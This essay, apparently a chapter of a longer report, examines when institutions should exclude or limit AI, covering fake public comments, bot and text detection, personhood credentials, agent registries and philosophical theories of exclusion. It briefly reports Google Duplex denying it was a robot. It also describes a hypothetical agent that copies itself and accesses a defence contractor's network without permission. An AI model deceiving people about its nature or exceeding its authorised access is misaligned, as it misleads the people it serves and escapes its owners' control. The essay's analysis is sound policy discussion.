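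Democracies already let people delegate a vote to another person in some circumstances. In Britain, a voter can appoint a proxy, but one proxy may act for no more than four people. If a million voters delegated their votes to the same AI model, it would far exceed this limit, even if each had chosen it freely. An error or hidden bias in the model could then decide an election. Voters should be free to take a model's advice, but this risk is a strong reason to require them to cast their own votes.

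A ban on AI agents casting votes is fairly easy to enforce in a polling booth, but not online. In Estonia, where about half the votes in the 2023 parliamentary election were cast online, an agent with access to a voter's computer and identity codes could in principle complete the whole voting process.

### Eighteen million fake comments

Public consultations had trouble with fake participants before modern chatbots existed. In 2017 the FCC received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

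Fake comments came from both sides. Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million comments supporting repeal. The campaign hired marketing firms to find supporters, often by offering rewards such as gift cards, but most of the firms made up people's consent. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal used simple software to submit another 7.7 million comments under invented names.

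Many of these comments were easy to spot because they repeated the same text. Ryan Singel of Stanford set aside the duplicates and form letters and found about 800,000 distinctive comments, 99.7% of which opposed repeal. A language model can avoid this repetition by wording every comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 AI-generated comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half the total, and people in a follow-up test couldn't tell them from human ones. Weiss then told the government and withdrew them.

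In 2025 the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments against proposed limits on gas heaters, sent through CiviClick, a commercial platform that advertises its use of AI. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written the comments. The agency's board rejected the limits by seven votes to five. The comments could have changed the result of such a close vote, but it isn't clear that they did.

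### Counting comments or reading them

Officials who count comments give people a reason to fake them. Even without fakes, a count is a poor measure of public opinion, because the people who write in are rarely typical. A random sample of 1,000 people would measure support to within about three percentage points, which 22 million self-selected comments can't do. If an agency needs to know how many people support a rule, it should commission a poll.

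The number of signatures on a petition is supposed to show how many people care. An identity check, perhaps with a personhood credential, could stop one person from signing more than once. It couldn't distinguish people who signed because an AI persuaded them from those who would have signed anyway. But human canvassers also persuade people to sign, and the signature is still the person's own choice.

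In most consultations, officials should read comments for their arguments and evidence. A good argument should count once, no matter how many people send it or whether AI wrote it. If an AI-written comment shows that a proposed rule would accidentally ban hospital generators, the agency should consider it.

Reading every submission takes a lot of work now that AI has removed the effort that used to limit their number. Software can group similar comments so that officials read each argument once. Officials would still need to check some of the groups, in case the software had grouped an unusual but important point with thousands of routine ones.

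Personal testimony is the exception, because people's experiences are the evidence. If 400 people living near a factory report breathing problems, it matters how many there are and who they are. AI may help them write their reports, but it can't supply the experience. An agency that relies on such reports should confirm that the people exist and contact some of them, as the Los Angeles agency did.

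## Telling humans from machines

A public agency can phone a few of the people who sent it comments and ask whether they wrote them, but a ticket seller with a million visitors in its queue needs an automatic test. The available tests prove different things, so a test that suits one exclusion rule may be useless for another.

| Method | What passing it suggests | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles and behavioural signals | The visitor acts like a human | Keeping out simple scripts |
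| Text detectors | The text reads like human writing | Choosing what to examine more closely |
| Identity documents | A particular named person is taking part | Bank accounts, elections |
| Personhood credentials | One distinct person is taking part | Per-person limits where names don't matter |
| Agent identification | The software acts for an authorised person | Admitting delegated agents |

None of these methods shows that a human did the work. A grandmaster with a valid passport may still be taking moves from an engine.

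### Puzzles, phone numbers and fees

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as reading distorted letters, that a website sets to tell people from programs. It works only while people are better at the puzzle, and *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) described AI systems that could already solve CAPTCHAs. A harder puzzle doesn't help if AI is better at it than many of the site's customers. Websites also look for unusual browsing patterns. Adler and colleagues expected this to expose AI agents at first, but to work less well as agents learned to browse like people.

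Email addresses and phone numbers are so easy to collect that they can't show that two accounts belong to different people, as Key Investment Group's 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts suggest. Charging for each account makes it expensive to open a thousand. But the charge falls hardest on poorer users, and a business that earns enough from each account will pay it.

### How many of those blocked are people?

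Suppose 10,000 entrants include 500 bots, and a test catches 90% of bots but wrongly flags 2% of humans. It blocks 450 bots and 190 of the 9,500 humans. About 30% of the 640 entrants it blocks are humans, and 50 bots still get in.

Suppose a test blocks 90% of bots and wrongly blocks 2% of humans. If 500 of 10,000 entrants are bots, it blocks 450 bots and 190 humans, so about 30% of those blocked are people. If only 50 are bots, it blocks 45 bots and 199 humans, and the share rises to 82%. As with statistical tests for cheating in chess, we need some idea of how common the offence is to judge how far to trust a flag.

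The institution can usually make the test more cautious about flagging people. A setting that flags only 0.2% of humans but catches only 60% of bots, for example, would block 19 people instead of 190 and let in 200 bots instead of 50. A ticket seller might prefer the original setting if the people it flags can show identification and carry on. A university that treats a flag as evidence of misconduct has much more reason to choose the cautious setting.

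### Why universities are dropping text detectors

Text detectors estimate whether AI wrote a passage. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) compares them with plagiarism software, which Goldbach used to build. Plagiarism software finds the source a student copied, and everyone at a hearing can look at that source. An AI detector produces a number without a source or an explanation, so an innocent student has nothing specific to rebut.

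Detectors may also treat some groups of students worse than others. Goldbach cites a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. The figure matches a 2023 result, so it is weak evidence about current software, but current detectors are still worth checking for the likely cause. People writing in a second language often use common words and simple sentences, and a detector may mistake predictable wording for a sign of AI.

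Even a small error rate affects many students at a large university. Washington State University cancelled its detector contract in February 2026, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). The software had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and a university memo estimated that it had wrongly flagged almost 1,500 of them, assuming a 1% error rate that the university had not measured. The university's hearing boards also found students "not responsible" in a third of the AI cases they heard from 2023 to 2025, because the detector's result was the only evidence. Some of those students may have cheated, but the university put them all through hearings without enough evidence to decide their cases.

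Yale has disabled the AI detector in Turnitin, a widely used program for checking student work, and Cornell thinks detection is unlikely to be a workable solution. In *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026), nine South African universities described their policies. Some had stopped using detectors, one had never used them, and many said a detector's result could not be conclusive evidence of misconduct.

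Neither the 61% nor the 1% figure measures how a 2026 detector performs on ordinary coursework. A university that wants to use one should first test it on essays its own students wrote under supervision, and report the errors separately for students writing in a second language. It should also require other evidence before accusing anyone. ICML's hidden phrases were far better evidence than a detector's score.

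Turning off detection software doesn't stop students from using AI. Goldbach describes research published in November 2026 by England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE. Drawing on the views of 244 staff and 91 students, it found that students could use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard while doing little themselves. Goldbach wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their work. Like STOC's video requirement, an oral defence tests whether someone understands what they submitted, even if it can't show who wrote each sentence. It takes more staff time than running a detector, but it gives students who did the work a fair chance to show it.

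### How a personhood credential works

Requiring an identity document would stop a ticket buyer from posing as 49 people, but the document also reveals the buyer's name, and often their address and date of birth. The ticket seller then has to keep that information safe. Identity checks that people complete at home have become less reliable because AI can produce convincing pictures of faces and documents.

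A personhood credential is supposed to show only that its holder is a distinct person. Adler and colleagues gave the idea its current name and form, drawing on research into anonymous credentials that began in the 1980s. It works as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a government or a private organisation, undertakes to give each person no more than one credential.
2. To enrol, a person provides evidence that depends on something offline, such as a passport or a visit to an office. The issuer checks that she is real and hasn't enrolled before, then puts a credential on her phone.
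3. When she joins a ticket site, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical proof that she holds a valid credential, and it doesn't reveal which one.
4. Her phone also creates a pseudonym for that site. If she tries to open a second account there, the site sees the same pseudonym and can refuse.
5. At another site she has a different pseudonym. The two sites can't link them, even by comparing records with each other and the issuer.
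6. The credential expires, or she has to confirm regularly that she still controls it, so a stolen one is useful only for a limited time.

In one simple design, the phone stores a secret number *s* and calculates

pseudonym = f(s, site),

where *f* is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The same secret and site always give the same pseudonym, while a different site gives one that looks unrelated. The phone must also prove that *s* belongs to a valid credential. Otherwise, its owner could invent a new secret for every account.

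Limiting each person to one credential per issuer is a direct defence against Sybil attacks. With one issuer and a limit of six tickets per credential, buying 273 Taylor Swift tickets would take the credentials of at least 46 people. Adler and colleagues prefer to have several issuers, so that no single one controls who counts as a person. But if a site accepts credentials from three issuers, one person could hold three and buy 18 tickets. A ticket seller could accept that or lower the limit, but elections must allow each person only one vote, so they should keep using an electoral roll.

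The credential doesn't make its holder fully anonymous, since a site may still recognise her browser or see her name on a payment card.

Adler and colleagues thought AI could not pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography, and they rely on both limits. The second may not last, so issuers should be able to replace the cryptography quickly if someone, with or without AI, finds a weakness in it.

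### World ID in 2026

The best-known system of this kind is World ID, from World (formerly Worldcoin), a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. People prove that they are unique by visiting an Orb, a device that photographs their irises. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), World had struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up, and in April 2026 it was making its technology open-source so that any app could use it. Dina's *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (2026) reports that World's foundation raised the money in July to expand World ID across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign.

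Since October, people in more than 150 countries have been able to download the World ID app. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* describes three kinds of proof. "Proof of Human" shows that someone is unique and still requires an Orb. "Proof of Presence" needs only a quick check by phone, and "Proof of Attributes" can confirm an age or nationality from government credentials without identifying the person. Only Proof of Human can support a per-person limit, so the number of countries with the app is a poor guide to how many people could prove they are unique.

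World also lets verified people authorise AI agents. In March 2026 it launched a test version of AgentKit, a toolkit initially for developers. It lets a person delegate their World ID to an agent, which can then prove that a unique human is behind it, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* reports that individuals can now link supported agents such as Claude Code and Codex to their own credentials.

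World argues that websites will need per-person limits because the number of agents can keep growing while the number of humans is finite. It has a product to sell, but the argument is sound. If a shop allows each person 100 page requests a minute, it makes little difference whether someone sends one agent or fifty, as long as the shop can tell that the same person sent them all.

### What the credential cannot show

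Personhood credentials are useful where an institution needs to count people, as with tickets, petitions and free trials. They do little for chess, peer review or coursework, where the institution needs to know who did the thinking. A reviewer can prove that she is a unique human and then submit a review that a model wrote.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Someone could verify a dating account and later hand it to an AI agent, and the site would find it hard to tell. It could watch for signs such as activity at all hours, but it would again be relying on error-prone behavioural signals. The credential would still limit the damage, because a swindler could run only one false romance account instead of a thousand, and couldn't easily return after a ban.

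### Privacy, exclusion, rental and power

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures Adler and colleagues cite. A credential based on passports or national identity cards would shut them out of any service that required it. An iris scan avoids the need for documents, but people have to reach a machine and trust the company that runs it. Some governments have restricted Worldcoin's data collection, saying it broke local law, though some later lifted the restrictions.

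Credentials also make mistaken bans harder to escape. Today, someone banned from a forum by accident can open another account. If the forum used credentials, the ban could be permanent, so any site that uses them needs a proper appeal process.

People will be tempted to rent out a credential that is worth money. If a reseller can make a profit of $150 on each ticket to a popular concert, a credential that allows six tickets could bring in $900. Requiring credentials would at least make accounts scarcer, and each ban would use up a credential. Low limits at each site make a borrowed credential less valuable, and regular checks that the original holder still has it make lending less convenient.

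Perhaps the most serious risk is the issuer's power. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, whose opinions readers might then dismiss as the work of bots. A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist. Private issuers may also have financial interests. World's foundation raised its $52 million by selling the project's own cryptocurrency, so the project may gain if more websites demand proof of personhood. Outside audits and a choice of issuers would reduce these risks. Institutions should also keep another way in for people who can't or won't get a credential, especially for essential services.

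### How many agents are there?

Limits on people are hard to apply to AI agents. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who lets an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because something in this group used a defence contractor's network without permission. The small models no longer exist, and none of the companies' systems accepts responsibility. It isn't clear who was responsible, or even how many agents there were.

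Neither models nor copies are a good unit for counting AI agents, since one model can run millions of unconnected errands and seventeen copies can work on a single errand. An agent may also combine models from several companies, last only a few minutes, or have all its parts replaced one at a time. A rule of "one account per agent" would do little to limit accounts, because anyone who wanted another account could start another copy.

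Arbel and colleagues distinguish two purposes for identifying AI agents. "Thin" identity links each action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity divides AI systems into stable units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the unit that misbehaved. They think the law needs both, because owners can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do. Similarly, employers can't prevent every crime by their employees, which is one reason the law also punishes the employees.

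A penalty works only if it affects the right individual or group. Arbel and colleagues give the example of identical twins who are both content as long as either gets what she wants. Punishing one while the other keeps the proceeds would deter neither, so the law should treat them as a single agent. Copies of an AI system that share a goal might be in the same position, but nobody can yet reliably determine a system's goals from the outside.

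Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. They expect the AI systems in charge to protect the corporation's money by giving control only to other AI systems with the same goals, and badly run corporations to go bankrupt. Over time, each surviving corporation would behave like a single agent. This prediction is speculative because it depends on how future AI systems respond to incentives.

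The proposed public registry is more practical. It would record each entity's owners and its agents' public keys. An agent would sign a request with its private key, and a shop or bank would check the signature against the registry, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine. The registry could also include limits, such as authority to spend up to $10,000 until a certain date. Other parties would not normally learn the owner's name, but investigators could obtain it.

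Arbel and colleagues want the law to require AI agents to register before taking significant actions, and to require businesses to check the registration. They don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check its registration, and some businesses would prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. A milder version of the requirement would cover only areas such as finance and healthcare.

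Thin identity is enough for most of the institutions that limit or exclude AI. A ticket seller needs to know which person has reached the six-ticket limit, and a trading regulator needs to know which firm to fine. But the registry would have to count owners, not corporations. Otherwise, one person could register a hundred algorithmic corporations and claim a hundred shares, much as the property manager did in Newark's referendum. The registry would also identify only the agents that use it, so an undeclared agent in a customer's browser would still look like the customer.

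### A duty to answer "Are you a machine?"

A general disclosure rule would at least make it an offence for operators to let their AI systems pass as human. Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021) proposes that "All autonomous AIs must identify themselves as such if asked". The AI's answer would include a cryptographic token that identifies the product and, for systems that learn, records their ownership and training history.

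One reason for the proposal was Google Duplex, a telephone assistant that used "um" and "uh" to sound natural. In tests by the New York Times in 2019, it claimed Irish heritage and denied being a robot. A person arguing with a debt collector or taking medical advice has good reason to want a truthful answer about whether they are talking to a machine. An honest company loses little by giving one, and the caller doesn't have to reveal anything.

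Stanford HAI raises a harder case, asking whether an AI crisis counsellor should be allowed to conceal what it is if it helps people only when they believe it is human. This looks like a poor exception, because a caller in distress may be relying on that belief more than anyone and would have the most reason to feel betrayed on learning the truth. The right disclosure is less obvious when software turns a customer-service worker's brief notes into polished replies. "A person using AI" would be accurate if the worker reads each reply and can change the decision, but not if the worker is watching fifty conversations and rarely intervenes, because the customer is then really talking to a machine.

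Telephone agents with realistic voices should identify themselves at the start of a call, because a duty to disclose only when asked won't protect people who never suspect a machine. Callers also shouldn't treat a missing token as proof that they have reached a human, because a dishonest operator can leave the token out.

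## General theories of when to exclude AI

Even with a perfect test for telling humans from machines, people would still have to decide which institutions should use it. Several legal scholars and philosophers have proposed principles general enough to cover a chess club, a bank and an electorate. Most were not writing about exclusion rules, so applying their principles to who or what an institution should admit requires some interpretation.

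### Abbott: treat the same behaviour the same way

Abbott (2020) argues in *The Reasonable Robot* that the law should not discriminate between AI and human behaviour. *AI Legal Neutrality*, an extract from the book, justifies this by the benefit to people. Abbott writes that current AI doesn't morally deserve rights because it lacks humanlike consciousness and interests. But laws written for people often favour humans or machines by accident. The public gets a worse result if these laws keep a driverless car off the road when it is safer than a human driver, or if they tax a firm in a way that leads it to replace a worker with a machine that does the job worse.

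Abbott's principle, which is close to the substitution test, works best where people care only about results. It works less well where the same behaviour is worth more from one participant than from another, as with the coding tasks that matplotlib keeps for beginners.

Abbott can reply that neutrality is only a default and that good reasons can override it. Abbott already makes an exception for voting, because people could easily create AI voters. The principle would then only put the burden of proof on whoever wants to exclude AI, without settling what would meet that burden. That could still matter in practice, since an airline would have to explain why a passenger may use a travel agent but not software.

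### Pasquale and Dennett: help people, don't impersonate them

In *The New Laws of Robotics*, Pasquale proposes four rules for people who build AI. Their systems should complement professionals instead of replacing them, should not "counterfeit humanity", and should not intensify zero-sum arms races. The systems must always show who created, controls and owns them.

The rule about professionals rests partly on the value of meaningful work, both to the people who do it and to the communities they help to govern. Pasquale is content with robotic meatcutters but uneasy about robotic day care. He thinks machines should take over dangerous or degrading jobs, provided the workers get fair compensation and a way into other roles. In Commonweal, he also defends the rule as a way to keep human beings "durably in control of technology". This seems the stronger argument, because if doctors stopped practising,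 nobody could tell when a diagnostic system had gone wrong, and hospitals would depend entirely on the company that supplied it.

But if a diagnostic system makes fewer mistakes alone than under a doctor's supervision, keeping the doctor in charge would harm some patients. Pasquale's best reply is that someone must still be able to check the system and take over if it fails. That would justify keeping enough doctors in practice to do this, but not putting one in charge of every consultation.

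The philosopher Daniel Dennett shared Pasquale's concern about impersonation. In a 2023 essay quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted to outlaw both making and distributing them. He compared them to counterfeit money, which makes people suspicious of real money too. If people can't tell who is real, they may become easy to manipulate or stop paying attention, and Dennett thought democracy depended on their informed consent.

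Dennett's remedy also came from banknotes, most of which carry a pattern that helps prevent copying. AI output would carry a similar mark, and phones and computers would warn users when they detected it. Wadler (2023), in *the problem with counterfeit people*, quotes Dennett endorsing the historian Yuval Noah Harari's demand to "make it mandatory for AI to disclose that it is an AI". In practice, Dennett's proposal is largely a disclosure rule with severe penalties.

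In *Counterfeit digital persons*, Schliesser (2023) calls Dennett's essay alarmist. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* credits Schliesser with the objection that democracy needs consent but not informed consent, since voters have often known very little. Dennett's defenders can answer that a voter who knows little can still vote for what she wants, whereas a deceived voter may vote for what someone else wants.

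AI that imitates people but is openly labelled as AI is a harder problem for Dennett. Someone who talks to a labelled companion every evening may still become attached to it and easy to exploit. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes how designers can encourage this by giving a companion a stable personality, a long memory and an apparent need to rest. A watermark would do little to counter the effects of these features. Dennett could fairly reply that manipulation is a separate wrong that needs its own rule, but then a ban on impersonation would cover only part of the danger he described.

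### Walzer: different goods, different standards

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that no single rule should govern the distribution of all goods. Each good should be distributed according to what it means to the people who share it. Medical care, for example, should go to the sick, and public office to the qualified. Walzer worries mainly about a dominant good, one that lets its owners acquire all the others, as when the rich can buy political power. He thinks history reveals "no single dominant good and no naturally dominant good", in a passage that Leibo and colleagues quote.

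Walzer's account extends quite easily to AI, though he wasn't writing about it. If each good has its own standard, an institution that distributes a good may set its own terms of entry. A chess federation can bar engines and a stock exchange can admit algorithms without inconsistency. His account fits the variety of existing rules better than a single principle for or against AI does.

It also suggests that computing power could itself become a dominant good, an objection that Abbott's principle doesn't cover. A company with enough computing power might accumulate publications, patents, concert tickets and political influence without meeting the standards by which people normally earn them.

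Leibo and colleagues apply the same argument to proof of humanity. If people need a biometric scan to vote, use a bank or hold a private conversation, passing the scan could come to matter more than being a good artist or a trustworthy friend. They also fear that poor people would sell their credentials to AI systems, and that others would then doubt whether any poor person online was real. A rule that is sensible for each institution could therefore do harm once all of them adopt it.

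Walzer's approach is hard to apply when people disagree about what a good means. A scientific paper gives knowledge to readers and credit to its author. Readers have good reason to welcome a correct proof from a machine, but a young researcher competing for a job may not. The best solution is to separate the two goods by publishing the proof and reserving the prizes for people. But some goods are hard to separate. A job provides a service to customers and an income to the worker, who usually loses that income when a machine takes over the service.

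### Hartzog and Silbey: damage without misuse

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a whole field, such as medicine, rather than a particular organisation, such as a hospital. They argue that AI damages these norms even when it works as intended.

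AI damages expertise because people get less practice at the tasks it does well, and junior staff may never learn them. When AI makes mistakes, someone has to find and repair them. AI also cuts short the arguments through which an institution notices that its rules are wrong. If software decides which medical bills an insurer will pay, a patient may learn only that the cost has gone up, and perhaps no one at the insurer discussed whether that was fair. Hartzog and Silbey contrast this with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who disobeyed orders in 1983 by not reporting an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a false alarm. AI also isolates people, because they spend less time working and disagreeing with each other.

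Unusually, they argue that better AI might make the problem worse. The more reliable a system becomes, the less reason people have to practise the skill or question the result.

Other parts of the paper are now out of date. Hartzog and Silbey say that AI "can only look backwards" and rarely produces original ideas, but STOC's new rules exist partly because AI can now solve important problems. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus admires the paper but thinks its argument is about current generative AI, not every possible kind of AI.

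Andrew Perlman, a law school dean, complains that Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare AI with institutions as they ought to be, in remarks reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* Someone who can't afford a lawyer, for example, may have to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. Hartzog and Silbey could reply that AI may help each client while the profession loses the people who would notice when the AI had the law wrong. Reviewing both papers for Jotwell in 2026, Paul Horwitz suggests that Hartzog and Silbey are guarding against a catastrophic and irreversible loss, while Perlman is weighing ordinary costs and benefits. Horwitz also thinks that people were losing their commitment to institutions long before AI arrived, and that AI is speeding up the decline.

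Hartzog and Silbey's argument is still too broad. They think they could make a similar case about financial institutions, yet stock exchanges have relied on algorithms for decades and still produce prices that people use. Their case is more convincing for institutions that train people and reach judgements, such as courts and universities. Their remedies are also narrower than their diagnosis, since they want outright bans on practices that do more harm than good, such as facial recognition surveillance, but don't propose removing AI from every institution.

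### Leibo and colleagues: personhood as a bundle

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of duties and rights that a society can separate, giving each kind of AI system whichever ones are useful. They think it is a mistake to begin by asking whether an AI system is really a person.

The law has given legal status to nonhuman things before. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage the ship caused, because its owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person after more than a century of struggle by local Māori, who regard it as an ancestor. Neither required anyone to believe that the ship or the river was conscious. An AI system could likewise own property and have a duty to pay for the harm it does, without having the right to vote.

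This approach is most useful for an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Pasquale's requirement that every system have a responsible party doesn't help if nobody can find one. Even a living owner may escape liability by saying that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. Leibo and colleagues suggest borrowing from Roman law, under which a slave owner could set aside a fund for a slave's business and be liable only up to the fund's value. AI agents would have to deposit money or carry insurance before trading. The amount would matter. If an agent with a $50,000 deposit and no other assets caused $200,000 of damage, its victims would recover only a quarter of their losses. The scheme would also need a registry, like the one Arbel and colleagues propose, to stop a punished agent from starting again under a new name.

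The approach is much less convincing for an AI system that can suffer and whose suffering is profitable. If personhood depends on what a community finds useful, the community might decline to protect such a system. Slave societies found it useful to deny full personhood to human beings. Leibo and colleagues reply that we have learned from painful experience what happens when people treat others as mere means, and that we can criticise a norm by its consequences without appealing to a deeper truth. But this works only if the victims' suffering already counts as a bad consequence. Leibo and colleagues also reject any theory that declares most people irrational or immoral, a principle that would make it hard to condemn slavery where most people accepted it. Their framework is more useful for deciding who should pay for damage than for deciding who deserves protection.

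### A corporation and a thousand hired people

Corporations own property, make contracts and sue people, so the law already admits participants that aren't human. Abbott treats this as a precedent, as do Leibo and colleagues, because corporations have only the rights that people find it useful to give them. Corporations fit Walzer's account too, since a company can buy a building but shouldn't be able to buy a vote. Pasquale's demand that AI reveal its owners is stricter than the rules for many companies, though that may be a reason to make company law stricter. Dennett's problem is also older than AI, since an American flour company invented Betty Crocker in 1921 to sign its replies to customers' letters. The deception was small and probably harmless, because so little depended on her being real.

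Corporations are a weaker precedent for autonomous AI than they seem, because people run them. Hartzog and Silbey stress that people inside an institution can challenge their superiors or become whistleblowers. A company run entirely by software might have the same legal form but no people inside it who could do either.

Suppose a company pays a thousand people to post political messages from a script. Abbott's principle handles this well, because the rule for a thousand bots should also apply to these workers. Dennett's principle misses them because they are real people, even though they may mislead the public just as badly. As Philosophical Disquisitions points out, we already fear powerful people with many human helpers, and AI mainly gives them more control and scale. Dennett's defenders would do better to object to deception about who is speaking, whether or not the speakers are human.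 Walzer could object that the company is turning money into political influence. Leibo and colleagues would want the law to apply to the employer, since punishing a thousand badly paid workers would achieve little.

Oddly, Pasquale's principles may favor using AI here, because reading a script all day may be the kind of degrading work that machines should take over. Hartzog and Silbey's argument still gives a reason to prefer people. Any of the thousand might refuse to take part or might send the script to a newspaper, while the company could more easily choose software that would do neither. The substitution test can miss this difference because it doesn't consider how many people have to keep a secret.

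### A disabled participant and a rubber stamp

A woman who can't speak or use her hands might take part in town meetings through AI that turns her eye movements into sentences. If the meeting allows human interpreters, Abbott's principle would also allow her software. But a meeting that barred all helpers, human or not, would be equally neutral and would still shut her out. Like the golfer Casey Martin, she needs an exception to the rule, and treating people and machines equally doesn't guarantee her one. Walzer's approach does better because it starts from the meeting's purpose. A town meeting is supposed to hear from residents, so it should let her use the software, though a typing contest might have good reason not to.

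Her software also fits Pasquale's idea of AI that complements people. Dennett wanted AI output to carry marks that "scream FAKE!", but marking everything she says this way would be humiliating and misleading, because a real person meant it. Her case is a counterexample to the claim that AI always isolates people, though Hartzog and Silbey could accept it, since their main target is indiscriminate use. Leibo and colleagues could assign all the rights and duties to her and none to the software, which seems right as long as she can correct a sentence before the software speaks it.

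A person who approves each step without judging it may have the same power to make corrections but never use it. Leibo and colleagues describe someone whose AI assistant first manages their schedule, then drafts their emails and eventually suggests their goals, until they become a "passive approver". Sometimes the workload makes real judgement impossible. An official who has to approve 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

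This official satisfies Pasquale's rules on paper, because the AI is assisting a professional and someone is responsible, but the official may be there only to take the blame. Dennett's rule does not apply, since the official is a real person. Abbott's principle would at least prevent a careless human decision from getting special treatment just because a human made it. Hartzog and Silbey best explain the problem, which is that the process lacks a point at which someone might stop and object. Walzer's approach helps show when this matters. Little is lost if a customer approves a basket of groceries without reading the list, but a defendant is entitled to jurors who have weighed the evidence. Leibo and colleagues would look for someone the law could hold to account, and a court could reasonably start with whoever designed a job that left no time for judgement.

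An institution can check whether officials actually review the decisions they approve by planting some that are deliberately wrong. If an official approves 19 out of 20 of these, the institution should treat the process as automated, whatever the official's job title.

### Is "it is not human" ever enough?

When people exclude an AI "because it is not human," they usually have some other underlying reason. A support group wants shared experience, and jurors are supposed to live under the same law as the defendant. One way to find the underlying reason is to imagine a non-human who has the missing quality. If Emma, the emulated human mind, had suffered the same kind of grief as the support group's members, it would be cruel to turn her away because of what she was made of.

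A human championship comes closer to being an exception. It shows what humans can do, much as an under-12 championship shows what children can do, and a 40-year-old needs no further explanation for being kept out of the children's event. "It is not human" is reason enough to refuse someone who wants to enter a machine. But excluding machines has a point only because people are interested in comparing themselves with others like them.

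It also matters who is owed a reason for the exclusion. If Abbott is right that AI has no interests, an institution owes the AI no explanation, though it may owe one to a person who wants to use the AI. A chess club can turn away a program without wronging it, but a bank that refuses a blind customer's AI agent should give her a better reason than that the agent isn't human. If AI systems came to have interests, institutions would owe them a reason too, especially institutions with power over them, as an electorate would have over Emma.

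### Who decides what an institution is for?

If a theory bases the exclusion of AI on an institution's purpose, the institution's members have an incentive to define that purpose in their own favour. For example, if AI learned to draft wills as well as lawyers do, a bar association could justify a ban on AI-drafted wills by declaring that the purpose of legal practice is "human counsel".

Philosophical Disquisitions raises a similar suspicion about the alarm over counterfeit people. Rulers often punished counterfeiters for threatening their control of the currency, which the rulers sometimes debased themselves. Educated professionals may likewise fear AI partly because it threatens their advantages. Three early studies found that less skilled workers gained the most from generative AI. This may not last, and the companies that own the technology may gain more than any workers. A selfish motive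 is a good reason to check an argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Someone who accepts Walzer's account can still criticise the bar association. Walzer takes the meaning of a good from the wider society, not from the profession that supplies it, and most people who want a will mainly want it to be valid. If firms had long sold standard wills without speaking to the client before AI, "human counsel" probably became the purpose only when AI began to compete with them. The bar association also has less freedom than a chess club, because people can't easily start another legal profession. Pattison and colleagues' demand for the least restrictive rule is therefore much more reasonable for the bar association than for the club.

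These criticisms are weaker when the whole society shares the self-serving idea. In a country where almost everyone believed that only men should practise law, neither public opinion nor the profession's record would have counted against a ban on women. Walzer could point to the dissenters, since few societies agree completely. But anyone who thinks the ban would have been wrong even without dissenters needs a standard that doesn't depend on what the society believes, such as the harm to women who wanted to be lawyers and to the clients they could have helped.
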